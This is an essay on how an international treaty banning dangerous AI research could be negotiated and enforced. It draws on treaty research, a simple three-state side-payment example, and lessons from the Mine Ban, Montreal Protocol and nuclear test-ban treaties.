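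Downs and colleagues also describe how rules on oil pollution from tankers became effective once they were easier to enforce. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to 30 times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Nearly every owner complied. An AI treaty could similarly require developers to run their largest research projects only in data centres with approved monitoring equipment. Inspectors could check compliance with this requirement more easily than with a general duty to avoid dangerous research.

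So deep agreements tend to need enforcement, but it's less clear that they need few members. Downs and colleagues suspected a trade-off between depth and membership but didn't know whether it was real. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that it depends on whether every member has to adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven states differ in how much pollution they would allow, and vote on a single limit. They end up with the limit that the sixth-strictest state prefers. If only the five strictest had joined, they would have ended up with the third-strictest state's preferred limit, which is lower. But if the treaty can set a different limit for each country, as the Kyoto Protocol did, admitting a reluctant state needn't loosen any other state's limit.

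The evidence from treaties is fairly encouraging. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared 211 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect, though many of the enforcement provisions were too weak to deter countries from joining. Treaties that offered help to all members got 79 percent more ratifications, and those that offered it to developing countries got 648 percent more. The 648 percent figure is probably inflated, because negotiators are most likely to include aid in treaties that they expect poor countries to join.

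A red line can't vary between countries in the way Gilligan's model allows, because the permitted amount is zero for everyone. A state that wants to do a little of what the treaty bans must change its mind or stay out, unless the others move the line. But members can contribute different amounts of money, start at different times and get different things in return.

### A ban with three possible members

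Suppose states A, B and C are considering a ban on a dangerous kind of AI research. A complete ban is worth 3 to each of them. B and C would each lose 1 by complying, but A would lose 4, because it does most of the research. A would be worse off by 1 overall, so it refuses. If B and C exempt A, the ban is worth only 1 to each state, since A's laboratories continue the research. A gets that benefit without giving anything up, while B and C only break even.

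| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full ban | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ban that exempts A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full ban, with B and C each giving A 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Full ban, if it costs A 8 | −5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

If B and C each give A a concession worth 1.25 on other matters, such as trade, all three do better than under the exemption, and the ban stays intact. Concessions totaling anywhere between 2 and 4 have this effect.

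Refusing to discuss an exemption reduces how much A must be offered to agree to the ban. If A thinks it can get the exemption, it will want more than 2 to give it up. If A believes that B and C would rather have no ban than grant the exemption, it will accept anything above 1. B and C can say this credibly because the exemption is worth nothing to them.

If the ban costs A 8, no payment works, because A would need more than 5 and B and C together gain only 4. Adding members that have little to give up under a ban could help, because they can contribute to the payment. Suppose two countries that do no such research join, and each gains 3 from a full ban at no cost. The total net gain rises from −1 to 5, and B, C and the two new members can afford to compensate A.

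The example assumes that everyone knows A's costs, but A has good reason to exaggerate them. Other states may also start dangerous projects in order to be paid to stop, as some refrigerant makers apparently did with HFC-23. B and C would each prefer the other to pay. A could also take the money and carry on in secret, so B and C should pay in instalments and only while inspectors are satisfied.

Some people would reject the table altogether because it puts a price on the harm. If A's research could kill millions of people elsewhere, A has no right to continue, however much it would lose by stopping. They can still pay A, because paying a state to respect a red line is different from accepting payment to let it cross. Britain agreed in 1817 to pay Spain £400,000 to outlaw its slave trade, immediately north of the equator and from May 1820 south of it. This rewarded Spain for ending something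 it should never have done, and the delay let some of the trade continue for more than two years, but Britain was paying for all of it to end. The payment's main fault was that it worked poorly, since slave ships kept sailing to Spanish Cuba for decades.

### What can be on the table

A coalition can't bargain over what the ban forbids, whom it binds or what its main terms mean. Almost everything else is negotiable, though most concessions become exemptions if taken far enough.

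| Subject | A bargain that keeps the ban | A disguised exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Poorer members get two extra years to train inspectors | The leading developer gets two extra years of the banned research |
| Who pays | Rich members fund the inspections | Members may pay a fee instead of obeying |
| Compute and expertise | Members share monitored computing power | Members hand over chips and never check how anyone uses them |
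| Inspection methods | Inspectors read sensitive records on site and take no copies | Military laboratories stay closed to inspectors |
| Forum | A UN body, or a new organisation in Shanghai | A body in which the accused can veto the findings |

The regional chip pools participants proposed at the Bridgetown summit could serve as side payments, and so could the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that, according to allAfrica, Guterres has proposed. Donors could reserve both for countries that accept the prohibition, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund helps the treaty's members. Recipients would also promise to let inspectors into their data centres and to turn away developers trying to escape stricter rules. Few frontier developers would move to Barbados or Kenya today, but such promises will become more valuable as frontier capabilities get cheaper.

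Giving countries computing power is risky because they might use it for the banned research. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Donors could reduce the risk by giving countries remote access to monitored data centres instead of chips, because donors could cut off that access.

Regional pools of computing power wouldn't tempt the United States or China, which already have far more. China would probably value easier access to American chips, but the United States restricts them because they would help China catch up.

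Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same terms is wasteful because some would have joined for less, but that separate deals take more work to negotiate. An AI coalition could offer standard terms to the many countries without frontier developers and negotiate separately with the few that have them.

### When generous offers backfire

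Some people get angry when anyone offers them something in return for a principle. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such exchanges "taboo trade-offs". In one experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending $1 million on a child's liver transplant and spending it on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who saved the child. But when the choice was between two children, they approved of taking a long time. People can accept a painful choice between two sacred things more easily than a choice between something sacred and money.

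Most of the early experiments used American students and imaginary cases. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed people with much more at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the concessions in question. Absolutists, who rejected any trade over the issue however much their people would gain, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees.

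Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set written for settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank and take in no refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, Palestinians also gave up their claim to a right of return. Giving up the claim changed almost nothing in practice, because Israel was taking in no refugees anyway, but the claim was sacred to Palestinians.

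The money made absolutists angrier and increased their support for violent opposition, while material offers made settlers and students who weren't absolutists less hostile. The symbolic concession softened the absolutists, cutting the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters among settlers. In similar deals for Palestinian students, a symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. These reactions weren't due to greater confidence that the deals would succeed.

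Material benefits can help even in this conflict. A more recent study, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians about possible peace deals and found that both groups preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. The most popular deals improved daily life, for instance through freedom of movement. Both results can be true, because an offer may please most people but infuriate a committed minority, who may be able to wreck the deal.

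Most disagreements about AI aren't sacred. A company that wants to release a risky model will usually stop if it is paid enough. But a technology can become sacred. *Sacred Conflicts* (The Dish, 2012) quotes Atran's report that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. National AI programmes could also become sacred if leaders keep presenting them as a test of sovereignty.

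Negotiators should therefore be careful about offering China chips in return for accepting inspectors, because the offer may look like an attempt to buy Chinese sovereignty. The United States might do better to admit the same inspectors to its own laboratories first, or to let China host the inspectorate. Both are small concessions compared with chips. Nobody has tested whether AI negotiators react this way, though, and diplomats may be less easily offended than the people they represent.

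### Everyone at once

Once a coalition's terms are settled, someone has to decide whom to approach first. A universal agreement leaves no country to which a banned project could move, and it gives a say to the people who would suffer from a disaster. allAfrica reports that Guterres believes the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. Shallow agreements can also do more good than their critics expect. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which broad, loose agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, strict ones.

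That model is about problems such as climate change, where every small cut helps. A loose ban on AI help with biological weapons would do much less good, because an attacker needs only one careless developer. Seeking consensus can also leave an agreement with little content. Downs and colleagues describe a plan to clean up the Mediterranean that won everyone's support by dropping any serious limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

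Supporters of a treaty can sometimes get around a veto. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and days later the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote. But a vote cannot make a state ratify a treaty. Seeking agreement from all governments suits prohibitions that nearly every government already supports, such as those on engineered diseases and child sexual abuse material. It is too slow for limiting the race between AI developers, since most governments have no frontier developer to restrain.

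### A willing group first

The Mine Ban Treaty shows how much a willing group can achieve without the most powerful countries. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and membership eventually reached 166. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 members have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines.

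The treaty may also have influenced some countries that didn't join. The United States stayed out, saying it needed mines in Korea. But for decades it made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country to clear them (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The treaty gained members without weakening its ban, perhaps because most of them had little military need for mines.

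Russia also stayed out, and it has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The five members that left the treaty all blamed the Russian invasion, and Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Ukraine couldn't legally leave, because the treaty doesn't let a country withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead, which the other members said isn't allowed. In December 2025, the US defense secretary ordered an end to geographic limits on American use of mines.

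Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Not all of this can be blamed on the treaty, since Myanmar, the country with the most casualties in 2024, never joined. But the ban didn't protect its members against countries that refused to join, and the members most afraid of Russia eventually decided it was too dangerous to keep.

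A willing group could move faster on AI. It could agree on definitions, train inspectors and practise on its own data centres while larger powers argue. The leaders who signed the Call for Control could form the core of such a group. They include the leaders of the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, but not the American or Chinese president. The European Commission's participation would also give the group some influence over access to the European market.

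The case against this route is that the participating countries don't build the most dangerous models. If twenty countries banned dangerous self-improvement research and the United States and China continued, the danger would hardly change. A treaty among the twenty would do more good if it covered incident reporting, because every report helps.

### The main rivals first

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 countries signed within months. A deal on AI between the United States and China could grow in the same way. It would cover nearly all frontier developers from the start, and two governments can tailor a bargain to each other's fears more easily than 190 can. According to allAfrica, Guterres warned that two countries and a limited number of companies can turn AI into a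 weapon. He meant this as a criticism, but the same concentration means that a useful agreement needs few signatures.

The 1963 treaty also shows what rivals may leave out. They couldn't agree on inspections, so they allowed underground tests and carried out hundreds more. France and China refused to join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Washington and Beijing might similarly ban what they can easily observe and exempt their military laboratories. They might also agree to keep powerful models away from everyone else, or ignore surveillance because neither wants limits on its own. And a deal between two governments can collapse when either withdraws, as the United States did from its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002.

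Even so, an agreement between the rivals is the most promising way to address racing and loss of control, because no other agreement would restrain the developers closest to the danger. Other countries should press for terms that let them join later and for inspectors who don't work for either rival.

### When the leader refuses

A state or company that leads in AI is the most important hold-out and probably the hardest to persuade, because under a ban it would lose its lead as well as the research. In the three-state example, it might be state A with costs of 8 instead of 4.

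Penalties could help where payments are too small. When the ban costs A 4, A gains 2 by taking the exemption instead of joining, so a penalty above 2 would make joining the better choice. Downs and colleagues argue that a penalty must hurt a violator at least as much as the violation benefits it, even if that seems disproportionate. For the United States, such a penalty would have to be something like losing the European market. But Europe depends heavily on American cloud services, so it would suffer too, and Washington would probably retaliate. A smaller developer elsewhere would be much easier to pressure.

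Exempting the leading state from a ban on research that could end in a loss of control would be a mistake. The most advanced laboratory would be free to carry on, and later hold-outs would ask for the same terms. The other states could instead agree to a ban that takes effect only when the leader joins. No state would fall further behind by signing, and the leader would know exactly what its rivals would give up in return.

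The ban may never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so. Its members built a worldwide network of sensors anyway, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. An AI coalition could likewise start inspecting its own members' data centres before the leader agrees to stop anything.

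The coalition can also cooperate with the leader under a separate, looser agreement. The United States rejected the mine ban but accepted the weaker mine rules from the 1996 consensus talks. An incident channel or a shared set of tests could work the same way for AI, as long as the leader can't rewrite the prohibition in exchange for taking part. The leader can still sign the stricter text if an accident or an election later changes its position.
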